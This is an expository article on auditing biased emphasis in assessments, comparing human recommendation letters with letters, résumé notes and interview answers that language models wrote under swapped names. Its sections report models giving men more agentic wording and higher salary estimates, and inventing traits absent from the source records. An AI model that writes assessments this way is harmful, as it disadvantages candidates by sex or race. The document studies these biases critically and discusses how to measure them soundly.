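# Measuring bias in what AI-written assessments mention and leave out

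## What biased emphasis is, and why equal scores do not rule it out

An assessment is any text that judges or describes a person for a decision, such as a reference letter, a résumé summary, a social worker's case note or a comment on a school essay. Language models, which are AI systems that write text in reply to a prompt, now produce many of them. No assessment includes everything in the record behind it, so its writer has to choose which facts to include, which to put first, how much space to give each one and how to word them. These choices make up the text's emphasis. Emphasis is biased when it depends on a trait, such as race or sex, that should not affect it. This can happen even when every stated fact is true and every score is equal.

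### Twelve facts and two notes

Take an invented résumé, sent in for a job as operations manager at a delivery company. It holds twelve facts.

| No. | Fact | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Led a team of eight for three years | Strength |
| 2 | Cut average delivery delays from nine days to four | Strength |
| 3 | Managed a yearly budget of $2 million | Strength |
| 4 | Holds a project-management certificate | Strength |
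| 5 | Trained eleven new colleagues | Strength |
| 6 | Won a customer-service award | Strength |
| 7 | Has a fourteen-month gap between jobs | Weakness |
| 8 | Finished a warehouse move two months late | Weakness |
| 9 | Has never used the scheduling software the job requires | Weakness |
| 10 | Has a degree in geography | Neutral |
| 11 | Lives in the same city as the employer | Neutral |
| 12 | Can start in March | Neutral |

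A recruiter gives this résumé to a language model twice, once under the name Mark Ellison and once under the name Claire Ellison, and requests a short note and a score each time. Suppose these come back:

> Mark led a team of eight for three years and cut average delivery delays from nine days to four. He also managed a $2 million budget. He has not used the scheduling software, but should pick it up quickly. Score: 7 out of 10.

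> Claire has a fourteen-month gap in her work history, which she should explain at interview. She trained eleven new colleagues, won a customer-service award and led a team of eight. She has not used the scheduling software and would need support with it. Score: 7 out of 10.

Emphasis has four parts, and the notes differ in all of them. One is evidence selection, the choice of which available facts to mention. Both notes mention the team and the software, but only Mark's mentions the shorter delays and the budget, and only Claire's mentions the training, the award and the gap between jobs. Mark has the same gap because the résumés are identical, but his note omits it.

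The notes also differ in order. Mark's opens with the team he led, while Claire's opens with her gap and mentions her team only after the training and the award. They differ in space too, meaning the number of words each fact gets. Excluding the score, 13 of the 39 words about Mark deal with a weakness, compared with 28 of the 43 about Claire. Much of that difference follows from selection, because a note with two weaknesses needs words for both. Some of it does not, because Mark's note includes the three years he led his team, while Claire's mentions her team but omits her three years.

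Framing is how a text words or judges a fact it mentions. For example, neither candidate has used the software, but their assessments say that Mark "should pick it up quickly" and Claire "would need support with it". Nothing in the résumé supports either prediction.

An auditor who compared Mark's and Claire's scores would find no difference, and checking the facts in each note against the résumé would reveal no errors. But the same score can accompany many different notes, since there are 495 ways to pick four facts out of twelve, even before order and wording vary. The notes may change nothing if the employer interviews everyone who scored a seven, but somebody will probably read them if two candidates have sevens and only one interview slot is left. How much slanted notes affect real decisions is a separate empirical question.

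These two notes also do not show that the name caused the difference. A model that wrote about Mark twice might produce two notes that differ just as much.

### Where models now write assessments

Local government in Britain already has tools for drafting such notes. *Building Local Transcribe for local government* (MHCLG Digital, 2026) describes one that the UK's local-government ministry is building with councils. It transcribes and summarises a conversation and drafts case notes, which an officer then reviews and edits. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, studied similar tools across 17 local authorities in England and Scotland through 39 interviews with social workers and managers. Staff use them to draft statutory assessments as well as case notes, according to Government Transformation's *Ada Lovelace Institute urges caution over AI scribe use in social care*.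 The institute's Parker (2026) wrote in *Scribe and prejudice?* that the tools could let social workers spend much more time with the people in their care, but warned of serious consequences if nobody reviews the output properly.

Dellarocas (2026) observed in *Gen AI Could Fix Performance Reviews—or Make Them Even Worse* that many managers now use AI to polish the narratives in performance reviews. *Managers let AI assess raises, promotions, even layoffs, survey finds* (Axios, 2025) describes a survey of managers who use AI in decisions about their staff. Only a third of them reported formal training in what the tools can and cannot do. The survey does not make clear how they use the tools, which could range from organising data for a review to putting the whole question to ChatGPT.

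*Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) describes hiring pipelines in which a model writes a résumé summary or competency assessment, and a recruiter or another AI system works from that text. According to ZenML's *Building LinkedIn's First Production Agent*, LinkedIn's Hiring Assistant goes through a job's qualifications and cites where a candidate's profile has evidence for each, for what may be thousands of applicants per job. The assistant is therefore selecting evidence, and a recruiter with thousands of applicants is unlikely to check much of it against the original profiles.

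### Disparate treatment and the correspondence audit

American law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination at work, both of which Title VII of the Civil Rights Act prohibits, as the U.S. Supreme Court set out in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex. Disparate impact means applying one rule to everybody when that rule falls harder on one group, even if nobody intended it. (In June 2026 the Justice Department declared the federal guidelines on disparate impact unconstitutional, though its opinion does not amend Title VII or end private claims, as the National Law Review reported in *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026).)

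Mentioning Claire's gap in her note but omitting Mark's from his would be disparate treatment if her name were the reason. An instruction to mention every gap would treat them alike, but it would disadvantage women more if women had more gaps. A test that changes only the name checks for disparate treatment.

Economists had such a test long before language models. In a correspondence audit, a researcher answers job advertisements with fictitious applications that carry randomly assigned names, then counts the replies. Because the names are random, a difference in replies that is too large to be luck must come from the names. Paper applications also avoid two problems with an earlier method, in which researchers sent matched pairs of actors to apply in person. The two actors always differed in some way an employer might notice, and they knew what the study was for, which could change how they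 behaved.

Bertrand and Mullainathan ran the best-known audit of this kind in Boston and Chicago in 2001 and 2002, and reported it in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). They used Massachusetts birth certificates to find names that were far more common among White babies or among Black babies. They then asked people in public places in Chicago which race each name suggested, and dropped the names that people did not link to the expected race. They typically sent four résumés to each job advertisement, two stronger and two weaker. In each pair, one résumé had a Black-sounding name and the other a White-sounding name. Researchers dispute what such names signal besides race.

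The researchers sent 4,870 résumés. Those with White-sounding names received callbacks 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for those with Black-sounding names. This gap of 3.2 percentage points was about as large as the effect of eight more years of experience. Better credentials also helped less on résumés with Black-sounding names. Callbacks rose from 8.5% for weaker résumés to 10.8% for stronger ones when the name sounded White, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% when it sounded Black, and the smaller rise could easily be due to chance.

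For 88% of the advertisements in the same data, the employer treated the two groups equally, mostly by calling nobody. Employers favoured the White applicants for 8.4% of advertisements and the Black applicants for 3.5%. So among the employers who treated the groups differently, about three in ten went against the general pattern. This is why nobody could have found the discrimination by looking at one employer's choice, and reading one pair of notes cannot reveal bias in a model for the same reason.

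In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters repeated the exercise with enough applications to compare companies. They sent 83,643 applications to 108 large firms, usually eight per job for up to 125 jobs at each firm. Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1% of applicants with distinctively White names and 23.0% of those with distinctively Black names.

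Kline and his co-authors found that the average gap in callbacks between men and women was almost exactly zero. But the gap varied from firm to firm by far more than chance allows, with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. Some firms favoured men and others favoured women, so the differences cancelled out in the average. Treatment can therefore be quite unequal even when the average gap is zero, in text as much as in callbacks.

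### Why text is harder to audit than a callback

A callback is a yes or a no, so it is easy to count, though Bertrand and Mullainathan called it a crude measure because it leaves out the job offer and the wage. Text is harder to compare. Claire's note could differ from Mark's in any of twelve facts, and in the order, length and wording of those facts. There is no natural way to combine these differences into one number, and a model's text also varies between runs of the same prompt.

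Models are easier to test than employers in one respect. An employer who received the same résumé under two names would become suspicious, so the field experiments had to send different résumés and rely on averages. A researcher can give a model the same record in two separate requests, changing only the name, and get a matched pair of outputs. Nghiem and colleagues extended this to eight summaries based on one résumé and one job posting, with one summary for each combination of two sexes and four racial or ethnic groups.

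A difference within a matched pair means little until the researcher knows how much the output varies when the prompt stays the same. To measure this variation, called the noise floor, the researcher runs the same prompt again with the same name and compares the two outputs. If a second note on Mark drops his budget and brings up his gap, the same differences between his note and Claire's are no evidence of bias. Nghiem's team ran every version twice for this purpose. They set the model to choose the most probable next word at each step, but even with that setting the software does not always return the same text.

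*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily random variation can look like bias. The paper studies how a chatbot treats its users, whose names it often has access to. In one example, a user asks for five simple projects for "ece", which can stand for early childhood education or for electrical and computer engineering. Suppose the chatbot picks each meaning half the time, whatever the user's name. If we pair a woman's answer with a man's, then in a quarter of pairs (0.5 × 0.5) the woman will get the childcare projects and the man the engineering ones, which looks like stereotyping. In another quarter, the reverse will happen.

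They correct for this by subtracting the reverse rate from the stereotyped rate, which gives zero here. In their actual example, ChatGPT gave engineering projects to a user named Anthony 95% of the time and to one named Ashley about half the time. If Ashley's rate is exactly half, the stereotyped combination appears in 47.5% of pairs and its reverse in 2.5%. The net rate is 45%, which chance does not explain.

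This kind of subtraction isolates directional differences, which favour one group on average. It removes instability, meaning changes that come with the name but favour no group on average. It is debatable whether instability also counts as bias, since a candidate whose note turned out worse because of her name has lost something, even if another woman gained as much from hers.

The choice of measure also affects whether biased emphasis is detected. Eloundou's team had too many responses to read, so they used a language model to judge each pair and instructed it to find no stereotype where the same content appeared in a different order. That instruction is sensible for a chatbot's answers, but for a note that opens with a gap in employment, it would leave out order, one of the four parts of emphasis. When they told the judge which response had gone to which group, it labelled nearly every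 difference a harmful stereotype, so they had to hide the groups.

In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five models give each candidate a salary estimate, a list of ten suitable jobs and a short rationale. The male and female versions of a résumé had the same work history, education and skills, and differed in name, title, pronouns and some gendered descriptions. Every model gave the male version a higher salary estimate on average, whether it played an ordinary recruiter or a senior one. The job lists differed only slightly, with somewhat more management posts for men. The rationales contained more words of warmth for women, but mostly because the models repeated descriptions that the researchers had put into the résumés. A researcher who saw only the job lists would have thought these models nearly unbiased. Scores can be equal when the text is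 not, and this study suggests that the reverse can also happen.

Anyone who tests many differences will find some by chance, so measuring everything creates a statistical problem. Kline and colleagues had 108 firms to judge, and at the usual 5% threshold about five would appear to discriminate even if none did. A false discovery correction limits the share of such chance findings among the differences a researcher reports. With that limit at 5%, they identified 23 firms that discriminated against Black applicants, and could expect at least 22 of those to be real cases. But the correction also causes researchers to miss real cases. Under the same limit, they could identify only one firm that discriminated against men and none that discriminated against women, although their data as a whole suggested that there were firms that did each.

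## Recommendation letters written by people and by language models

Recommendation letters are an obvious place to look for biased emphasis, because the writer chooses almost everything they mention and how to word it. Researchers have analysed thousands of real letters, mostly for university and hospital posts in the United States. Some found that letters describe women as warmer and men as more driven, while others found almost no difference. But the women and men who apply for a post do not have identical records, so it is hard to separate a writer's bias from real differences between candidates. With a language model, researchers can avoid this problem by giving it the same record twice, once under a woman's name and once under a man's.

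### Counting words from a list

In the standard method, a researcher picks a category, such as warmth, and lists words that express it. Software counts how often those words occur in each letter and divides by the letter's length, so that long letters do not score higher just for being long. The researcher then compares the averages for women and men, ideally with a regression that controls for other factors that might affect the wording, such as how much each candidate has published.

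Five categories come up again and again:

| Category | What it conveys | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic | Drive and leadership | confident, ambitious, assertive, independent |
| Communal | Warmth and helpfulness | kind, helpful, sympathetic, caring |
| Standout | Exceptional quality | superb, outstanding, exceptional |
| Effort ("grindstone") | Hard work | hardworking, conscientious, thorough, dependable |
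| Doubt-raising | Reservations, faint praise or irrelevance | "will become better than average", "very active in church" |

Software can count the words in the first four rows. Doubt raisers are harder to count because a phrase like "very active in church" isn't negative in itself. It raises doubt only because a reader wonders why the writer had nothing better to say, so researchers have had to find such phrases by reading the letters.

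Word counts are easy to produce and repeat, but they ignore context. In *Gender and Letters of Recommendation for Academia*, Madera, Hebl and Martin (2009) pointed out that their software scored a candidate the same for being conscientious as for having worked with a conscientious research assistant. They also had three people who did not know the hypotheses rate how agentic and how communal each description was. These ratings correlated with the word counts at only 0.12 to 0.19, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none, so the two had less than 4% of their variation in common. Readers may therefore not notice a gap that appears in word counts, and may notice others that the counts miss.

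Word lists also don't separate evidence selection from framing. If "led" appears more often in letters about men, their referees may have mentioned more leadership posts or described the same posts in stronger terms.

### What researchers found in real letters

Trix and Psenka (2003), in *Exploring the color of glass*, read 312 letters for people hired by a large American medical school between 1992 and 1995. Of these, 89 were for women, 222 for men and one for a couple. The clearest difference was in doubt raisers, which appeared in 24% of the women's letters and 12% of the men's. Letters for women were also more likely to lack something basic, such as any detail about the candidate's record (15% against 6%). Effort words appeared in 34% of the women's letters and 23% of the men's, but Trix and Psenka gave no significance test for that gap, and with so few letters for women, it is borderline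 whether chance could explain it.

In their data, whether men's or women's letters come out ahead on standout words depends on how one counts. Slightly more of the women's letters contained at least one such word (63% against 58%). But among the letters that had any, those for men averaged 2.0 and those for women 1.5. Multiplying the share by the average gives about 1.16 standout words per letter for men and 0.95 for women. The gap narrows to 0.46 against 0.42 per hundred words, because the men's letters were longer (253 words against 227).

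The word "research" followed a similar pattern. About half the letters for each sex mentioned it, but among those letters, 62% of the ones for men mentioned it more than once, compared with 35% of the ones for women. An auditor who checked only whether each letter mentioned research would have missed this difference.

Trix and Psenka also found a clear case of evidence selection. One referee's letter supporting a cardiologist did not mention that she had been head of paediatric cardiology. Overall, 12% of letters about men gave such a title, compared with only 3% of letters about women. But Trix and Psenka did not know how many of the women had held such posts, so they could not tell how often referees had left one out. Calculating a mention rate requires that information, because a referee can omit a title only if the person has held one.

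Their study had other weaknesses. It covered only people who got the job, the researchers scored the letters themselves, and they treated the letters as independent even though each candidate had about three. Schmader, Whitehead and Wysocki (2007), in *A Linguistic Comparison of Letters of Recommendation*, used software to analyse 886 letters for 277 applicants in chemistry and biochemistry, and found more similarities than differences. According to Madera and his co-authors, men's letters had more standout words, but men's and women's letters did not differ statistically in length, in positive or negative language, or in words about research and teaching. Only 42 of the applicants were women, so the study could easily have missed modest differences.

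Madera, Hebl and Martin studied a more balanced group, analysing 624 letters for 194 applicants to junior posts in a psychology department between 1998 and 2006. Their statistical model allowed for several letters about one person, and they controlled for seven factors, including publications, honours, years in graduate school and courses taught. Letters about women had more communal adjectives and more words about other people, such as "children" and "colleagues", while letters about men had more agentic adjectives. But the letters did not differ by gender on a broader measure of agency, which counted words about thinking, action and achievement.

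The differences they did find were small. Communal adjectives made up 0.69% of the words in an average letter and agentic ones 0.81%, which comes to three or four of each in a letter of 500 words. The researchers acknowledged that one or two words could make a difference at such low rates. They thought small gaps still mattered because they might add up over a career. (They also asked professors to rate the letters, which belongs with the later question of whether slanted text changes decisions.)

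Researchers can avoid word lists by grading the whole letter. *Gender and culture bias in letters of recommendation* reports that Dutt and colleagues did this in 2016, classing 1,224 letters for geoscience fellowships as excellent, good or doubtful. Women were half as likely as men to get an excellent letter, though men's and women's letters did not differ in length. The gap in excellent letters is much larger than the gaps most word counts find. Word lists may miss what matters, or the candidates may have differed in ways the grades picked up.

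*Why so Few, Still?* describes a later study, led by Madera (2018), of recommendation letters for assistant professor jobs. Letters about women contained more doubt raisers than letters about men, even after the researchers controlled for productivity and postdoctoral experience. One referee wrote that a candidate was "unlikely to become a superstar", but very solid. The most striking result from the medical school has therefore held up in another setting and with better controls.

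Other studies have found very little bias. *Linguistic Analysis of Racial and Gender Biases in Letters of Recommendation* reports no significant differences between 239 letters for women and 192 for men who applied to train in neurology. The sex of the referee made no difference either. When the researchers split the letters by academic rank, they did find that full professors used more gendered language about men (p = 0.002). That difference may be real, but splitting letters several ways and checking several measures each time makes a chance finding more likely.

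The largest and most recent of these collections is in *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* (Alexander, Pal and colleagues, 2026), which uses 8,992 letters for applicants to an American anaesthesiology programme. The researchers tested whether a language model could guess a candidate's sex after they had hidden the obvious signs, rather than using a fixed list. They replaced names with placeholders and changed all the male terms to female ones, so every candidate became "she". The best model still guessed correctly 68% of the time.

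This result is weaker evidence of hidden cues than it sounds, because 69% of the letters were for men and answering "man" every time would have scored slightly higher. To account for this imbalance, Alexander and colleagues put more weight on a score that treats the two sexes equally, and concluded that the models beat chance. The words that pointed to a woman included "emotional" and "humanitarian". A referee who calls women emotional may well be stereotyping them, but "humanitarian" could mean that more of the women had done humanitarian work.

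### Why real letters cannot settle the question

In all of these studies, the letters may differ because the applicants themselves differed. *Gender Bias in Letters of Recommendation for Cardiothoracic Surgery Applicants* covers 1,707 letters, and the men in it had scored on average at the 61st percentile on their training exams, while the women had scored at the 51st. If referees praised the men's knowledge more, they may just have been reporting exam results.

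Controls help with anything that appears on a CV. Madera and colleagues argued that because they had controlled for productivity, the behaviour behind it could not explain why men got more agentic words. They had much less evidence to rule out a similar explanation for communal words, because nobody records how kind applicants are. The letters would look the same whether the women in their sample really were more helpful to colleagues and unbiased referees said so, or the women and men were equally helpful but referees felt more comfortable saying so about a woman.

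*Gender-based differences in letters of recommendation written for ophthalmology residency applicants* compares letters for women and men who happened to have similar exam scores, grades and activities. The letters still differed on four of the software's measures. Letters for men rated as more "authentic", and the other differences involved leisure, feeling and biological processes. These are unexpected measures for bias to affect. The software has dozens of measures (74 in the version that Madera used), enough to produce about four differences by chance at the usual 5% threshold. However, a study of urology letters also found the difference in authenticity, so that difference may not be due to chance.

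A better solution is to have people assess the same record under different names. *Why so Few, Still?* describes an experiment in which 238 psychologists reviewed a CV. Those who saw a woman's name on it made four times as many doubt-raising comments as those who saw a man's name. The CVs were otherwise identical, so differences between candidates cannot explain this. But each psychologist could give only one first reaction, so an experiment like this needs many participants to produce a single comparison. With a language model, a researcher can repeat the comparison thousands of times.

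### One biography, two letters

Wan, Pu and colleagues (2023), in *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model*, were early to try this with letters. They first asked ChatGPT for reference letters for Kelly or Joseph, giving only the person's name, sex, age and occupation. Five ages and twelve occupations made 60 letters for each name. The model had to make up everything else, so any difference came from what it associated with a woman called Kelly or a man called Joseph.

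They counted words from nine lists and compared the letters using an odds ratio, which is the odds that a word in Joseph's letters comes from a given list divided by the same odds for Kelly's. When the listed words are rare, a ratio of 1.18 means that Joseph's letters used about 118 of them for every 100 in Kelly's.

| Word list | Odds ratio, Joseph to Kelly |
|---|---|
| Masculine | 1.25 |
| Agentic | 1.18 |
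| Ability | 1.08 |
| Leadership | 1.07 |
| Standout | 1.06 |
| Professional | 1.00 |
| Communal | 0.91 |
| Feminine | 0.85 |
| Personal | 0.84 |

Eight of the nine ratios lean in the stereotyped direction, but several are close to 1. Wan and colleagues ran no significance tests on them because they had so few letters. They also used only one name for each sex and did not measure how much two letters about Kelly would differ. Some of the word lists are too broad. The list of standout words includes "most", so "most of her time" would count as high praise.

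For their main experiment, they took 3,014 Wikipedia biographies of actors, chefs, comedians, dancers and others, and made a male and a female version of each by inserting random names and switching the pronouns. ChatGPT then wrote 6,028 letters, one from each version. Alpaca, a small open model from Stanford, often produced something other than a letter, but 4,228 of its attempts were usable.

For these letters, Wan and colleagues used software to classify each sentence as formal or informal, positive or negative, and agentic or communal. With both models, letters about men contained more agentic sentences, and the difference was far too large to be chance. The other results were weaker. ChatGPT was clearly more positive about men, and Alpaca was clearly more formal about them, but the gaps in ChatGPT's formality and Alpaca's positivity both had p-values of 0.07. Wan and colleagues counted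 these as significant because they used a threshold of 0.1. They also used one-sided tests, which make it easier to find a difference in the expected direction.

With thousands of letters, even a slight difference becomes statistically significant. ChatGPT's gender gap in agentic sentences was about a quarter of a standard deviation, small enough that many individual pairs of letters would show no gap, or one that favoured the woman.

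The individual words match the stereotype less closely than the sentences do. "Warm" and "emotional" were among the ten adjectives most typical of ChatGPT's letters about women, but "kind", "humble" and "generous" were among the ten most typical of its letters about men. Alpaca's most typical adjectives for men included "dependable", one of the effort words that Trix and Psenka had found more often in letters about women. Some of the most typical nouns, such as "actress" and "father", only show the sex of the person described.

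Wan and colleagues measured style across all the letters but did not count which facts from a biography ended up in each one. One pair of letters suggests that the selection of facts may have differed too, though they picked that pair by hand. The man's letter cited his experience in the food industry, while the woman's praised her kindness and willingness to help others.

### Traits the model invented

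A human referee may know from years of working with a candidate that she is easygoing, but a model given only her biography has no basis for saying so unless the biography does. Wan and colleagues therefore looked separately at the claims that the models had made up. They used another model to check whether each sentence in a letter followed from the biography, and counted it as invented if it did not. This definition is broad. It would count "she is a joy to work with" as invented if the biography only listed her films.

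They then compared the invented sentences with the full letters and concluded that the models amplified gender bias when inventing content. ChatGPT's invented sentences about women were less agentic than the letters as a whole, while those about men were more formal and more positive.

But the way they set up the tests undermines this conclusion. For men, they tested only whether the invented text was more agentic, formal or positive than the full letter. For women, they tested only whether it was less so. They took a p-value of 1.00 for agency in ChatGPT's invented sentences about men to mean no amplification. A one-sided p-value that high means there was a strong difference in the opposite direction, so the invented sentences about men were also less agentic than the full letters. On every measure, with both models, invented text differed from the full letter in the same direction for women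 as for men.

So they found that invented sentences differ from those based on the biography. To show that models invent more stereotyped traits for women, they would have to compare the invented sentences about women with those about men. The examples they quote do fit the stereotype, with an "easygoing nature" for her and "natural talent" for him, but again they selected these by hand.

### Classifying sentences instead of counting words

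The software that sorted sentences into agentic and communal was new in 2023 and not very accurate. Wan and Chang (2024), in *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?*, built a better one. They took sentences from Wikipedia biographies and had GPT-3.5 rewrite each one twice, once to stress achievement and once to stress service to others. Two people then labelled the results, and the researchers removed the ambiguous ones, which left 3,724 sentences. They trained BERT, a small language model, on most of these and tested it on 373 it had not seen.

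It classified 91.69% of the test sentences correctly, compared with 66.49% for the 2023 classifier and 46.65% for a method that matched words from a list. The word-matching method had apparently called every sentence communal, since 174 of the 373 test sentences, or 46.65%, were communal. It probably found no listed words and fell back on a default. The list was therefore useless on these sentences, but the 46.65% figure doesn't measure how often a list is wrong when it does find a match.

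The new classifier could also score well below 91.69% on real letters, just as the 2023 classifier fell from about 90% on its own test sentences to 66.49% on the new ones. GPT-3.5 wrote the new test sentences to be clearly agentic or clearly communal, which most sentences in a letter are not. The new classifier also has no neutral option, so it has to label "I have known her for three years" as agentic or communal.

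Wan and Chang used it on texts from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and two small open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. Their prompts stated only a person's name, race, sex and occupation or department. For comparison, they ran it on human-written biographies and student reviews of professors. The table shows how much higher the share of agentic sentences was in texts about men than in texts about women, in percentage points.

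| Type of text | People | ChatGPT | Mistral | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 5.1 | 4.2 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| Reviews of professors | 0.9 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 5.8 |
| Reference letters | no data | 4.7 | 5.4 | 4.7 |

Wan and Chang concluded that language models are more biased than people, but for biographies this is true of only one of the three models. The human biographies also describe real women and men with different careers, so the gap between them may reflect those careers as well as bias. The reviews support the conclusion better, though they too are about different people.

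Breaking the reviews down by department does not help much, because the groups are so small that differences between them are likely to be mostly noise. Wan and Chang drew attention to accounting, sociology and chemistry, where reviews of men were much more agentic, and noted that men dominate these fields. But the accounting figure rests on 20 reviews of women and 42 of men. In economics, the only ten reviews of women were more agentic than those of men.

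The researchers had no letters written by people, so they used the letters from the 2023 experiment instead, which language models had written from fixed biographies. In those letters, 57.5% of the sentences about men were agentic, compared with 55.2% of those about women, a gap of 2.3 points. This isn't evidence about how people write, but it allows a comparison between two ways of prompting a model. ChatGPT's gap with bare prompts was 4.7 points, about twice as large. In a letter of twenty sentences, the gap is roughly one sentence with a bare prompt and half a sentence with a biography. The prompts differed in other ways too, but it makes sense that a model relies less on stereotypes when it has facts to write about.

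The share of agentic sentences in ChatGPT's letters also varied by race. It was 59.9% for White men, 56.7% for Black men, 55.1% for White women and 52.3% for Black women.

Wan and Chang also tried adding an instruction to show no bias in agency across gender or race, and reported that this often made bias worse. Their overall score, which combines race and sex, did rise in five of nine cases, but the gap between women and men shrank in seven. It fell from 4.7 points to 1.2 in ChatGPT's letters, and from 5.8 to 1.5 in Llama 3's reviews of professors. In ChatGPT's reviews, the gap reversed to favour women, while in Mistral's reviews it nearly doubled. Such an instruction clearly has an effect, but we can't predict that effect without testing it on the model and task in question.

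### Beyond the first models

These experiments used GPT-3.5, Alpaca and the small versions of Mistral and Llama 3, which are far weaker than the models people use today. We can't predict what a current model would do from the size of the gaps in these older models.

Kaplan and colleagues found in 2024 that ChatGPT's letters followed gender stereotypes with some prompts and went against them with others, according to *Gender Bias in LLM-generated Interview Responses* (Kong, Lee and colleagues, 2024). Kong's team tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude on answers to job interview questions rather than letters. They used 70 common names for each sex and 60 jobs, and compared the answers on 51 measures from the same word-counting software that Madera had used. All three models used more language about achievement and risk in answers for male applicants, and more about emotion and other people in answers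 for female applicants. The prompts contained a name, pronouns and a job but nothing about the applicant's record, so the models could again make up the details.

The 2026 résumé study by Keita and colleagues gave newer models detailed records, and most of the extra warmth in the models' rationales about women came from the résumés. A word list counts a description copied from a résumé the same way as one the model made up.

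## People who choose their reasons to fit the candidate

An employer who turns a woman down because she lacks experience has a good reason if experience matters for the job, unless he would have overlooked the same lack in a man. You can't tell from one decision whether he would have, so psychologists have designed experiments to test whether people change their reasons to suit the person they are judging.

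### Crossing the name with the evidence

Suppose Mark and Claire are the finalists for a manager's job. We ask 200 people to choose between them and give their main reason. A random half see version A, in which Mark has the better degree and Claire has more experience. The other half see version B, which is identical except that Claire has the better degree and Mark has more experience. The table shows invented results.

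| | Chosen when holding the degree | Chosen when holding the experience |
|---|---|---|
| Mark | 70 of 100 (version A) | 60 of 100 (version B) |
| Claire | 40 of 100 (version B) | 30 of 100 (version A) |

Suppose everyone cites the strength of the candidate they chose. In version A, 70 people explain that a manager needs a good education, and in version B, 60 people explain that nothing replaces experience. Each reason is true of the candidate and relevant to the job, and nobody contradicts themselves, because each person saw only one version. But 70 people chose the candidate with the degree when that was Mark, and only 40 did when it was Claire.

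These people slightly preferred degrees to experience, since 110 of the 200 chose the candidate with the degree. If the names had made no difference, Mark would have received about 55 votes in version A, where he had the degree, and 45 in version B, where he didn't. He received 15 more than that in each version.

We can also estimate how many people gave a reason that they would have dropped for the other candidate. Only 40% chose the degree when Claire had it. So of the 70 people who cited Mark's degree, at least 30 or so would have passed over the same degree in her. Nothing in their answers shows which 30. (Courts look for a similar inconsistency when they compare an employer's stated reasons across people.)

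This is a crossed design, meaning each candidate holds each strength equally often. With version A alone, Mark's 70 votes might only show that people value degrees. Crossing also makes the evaluator choose between two kinds of merit, whereas a simple name swap gives the same record to two names. The design still needs enough participants, because with 20 people per version instead of 100, the same percentages would be 14 votes against 8, and it would be borderline whether chance could explain the gap.

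### Choosing, weighing and perceiving

*Casuistry and Social Category Bias* (Norton, Vandello and Darley, 2004) reports six studies of how people justify their choices between candidates for jobs and college admission. The paper uses "casuistry" to mean justifying a decision with plausible but misleading arguments. In the hiring case, one candidate had more education and the other had more experience, and evaluators tended to cite whichever strength the man had. Across the studies, people inflated the value of their preferred candidate's qualifications, which let them appear unbiased to themselves and others.

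The preferred candidate did not always come from the advantaged group. In the admissions case, people chose between a Black and a White applicant with different strengths, and the researchers randomly assigned each set of strengths to one of the applicants. Axt, Nguyen and Nosek report in *The Judgment Bias Task* that participants favoured the Black applicant whichever strengths that applicant had. A crossed design detects bias in either direction, so it can also detect bias in evaluators who are trying to compensate for discrimination.

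In *Constructed Criteria*, Uhlmann and Cohen (2005) asked participants to evaluate an applicant for police chief who was either streetwise or well educated, and either a man or a woman. The applicant's sex did not affect how participants rated such traits, but it did affect how much they thought each trait mattered for the job. When the applicant was a man, they gave more weight to whichever qualities he had. The participants who did this also considered themselves more objective. An auditor who only checked whether a text described men and women in different terms would miss this bias, because it affects how much each quality counts.

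In *Processes in Racial Discrimination* (Hodson, Dovidio and Gaertner, 2002), White students judged Black and White college applicants, some of whom had good school grades but poor test scores, or the reverse. Students with more prejudiced attitudes gave more weight to whichever measure the Black applicant had done worse on. They had less opportunity to do this when grades and scores agreed. An audit that uses only clearly strong and clearly weak records could therefore miss an evaluator's bias in judging applicants with mixed records.

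Sommers and Norton (2007), in *Race-Based Judgments, Race-Neutral Justifications*, applied the design to jury selection. American lawyers can remove some prospective jurors without giving a reason, but the Supreme Court ruled in *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986) that they may not do so because of race. Participants considered two prospective jurors, one who knew about police misconduct and one who was sceptical of statistics. The researchers varied which one was Black. Participants removed the Black juror more often, but rarely mentioned race. According to *Negotiating peremptory challenges*, 96% said their most important reason was the first juror's knowledge of misconduct or the second's doubts about statistics.

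The evidence of bias is that participants' choice of juror changed with race while their stated reasons stayed race-neutral. The 96% figure doesn't show bias on its own, because those reasons were the obvious objections to the two jurors and a fair-minded participant would have cited them too. Prejudice is one possible motive, but a prosecutor might also remove Black jurors simply to win, because they are on average less likely to convict, particularly when the defendant is Black. That decision would still be based on race, and the stated reason would still conceal it.

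In all of these experiments, the facts were clear and people decided how much they should count. Darley and Gross (1983), in *A Hypothesis-Confirming Bias in Labeling Effects*, tested whether a label can change what people think the facts are. They led some viewers to believe that a schoolgirl came from a well-off home and others that she came from a poor one. Among viewers who then watched the same film of her answering test questions, those who thought she was well off judged her abilities higher and described her performance in ways that supported that judgement. Judgements differed much less among viewers who had seen only her background and not the test. The test apparently gave people evidence they could cite for what they already expected, so seeing it made their judgements more biased.

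This experiment varies only the label on a single performance, so it isn't crossed. Viewers judged the same answers differently, which is framing rather than evidence selection (choosing which strength to cite).

### The police-chief result did not replicate

The police-chief experiment had a small sample. In *Creative destruction in science* (2020), Tierney, Hardy and colleagues repeated it with a much larger sample and combined it with materials from a related experiment that Uhlmann and Cohen had published in 2007. Uhlmann was on the new team, so a misunderstanding of the original is unlikely to explain the outcome.

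The replication found no overall effect of the applicant's sex on the hiring criteria. Male evaluators slightly favoured the women, by about an eighth of a standard deviation, and female evaluators showed no consistent preference. Participants who saw themselves as highly objective shifted the criteria in favour of the women, the reverse of the original result. Of 194 scientists who forecast the results, 184 predicted that male evaluators would discriminate against women.

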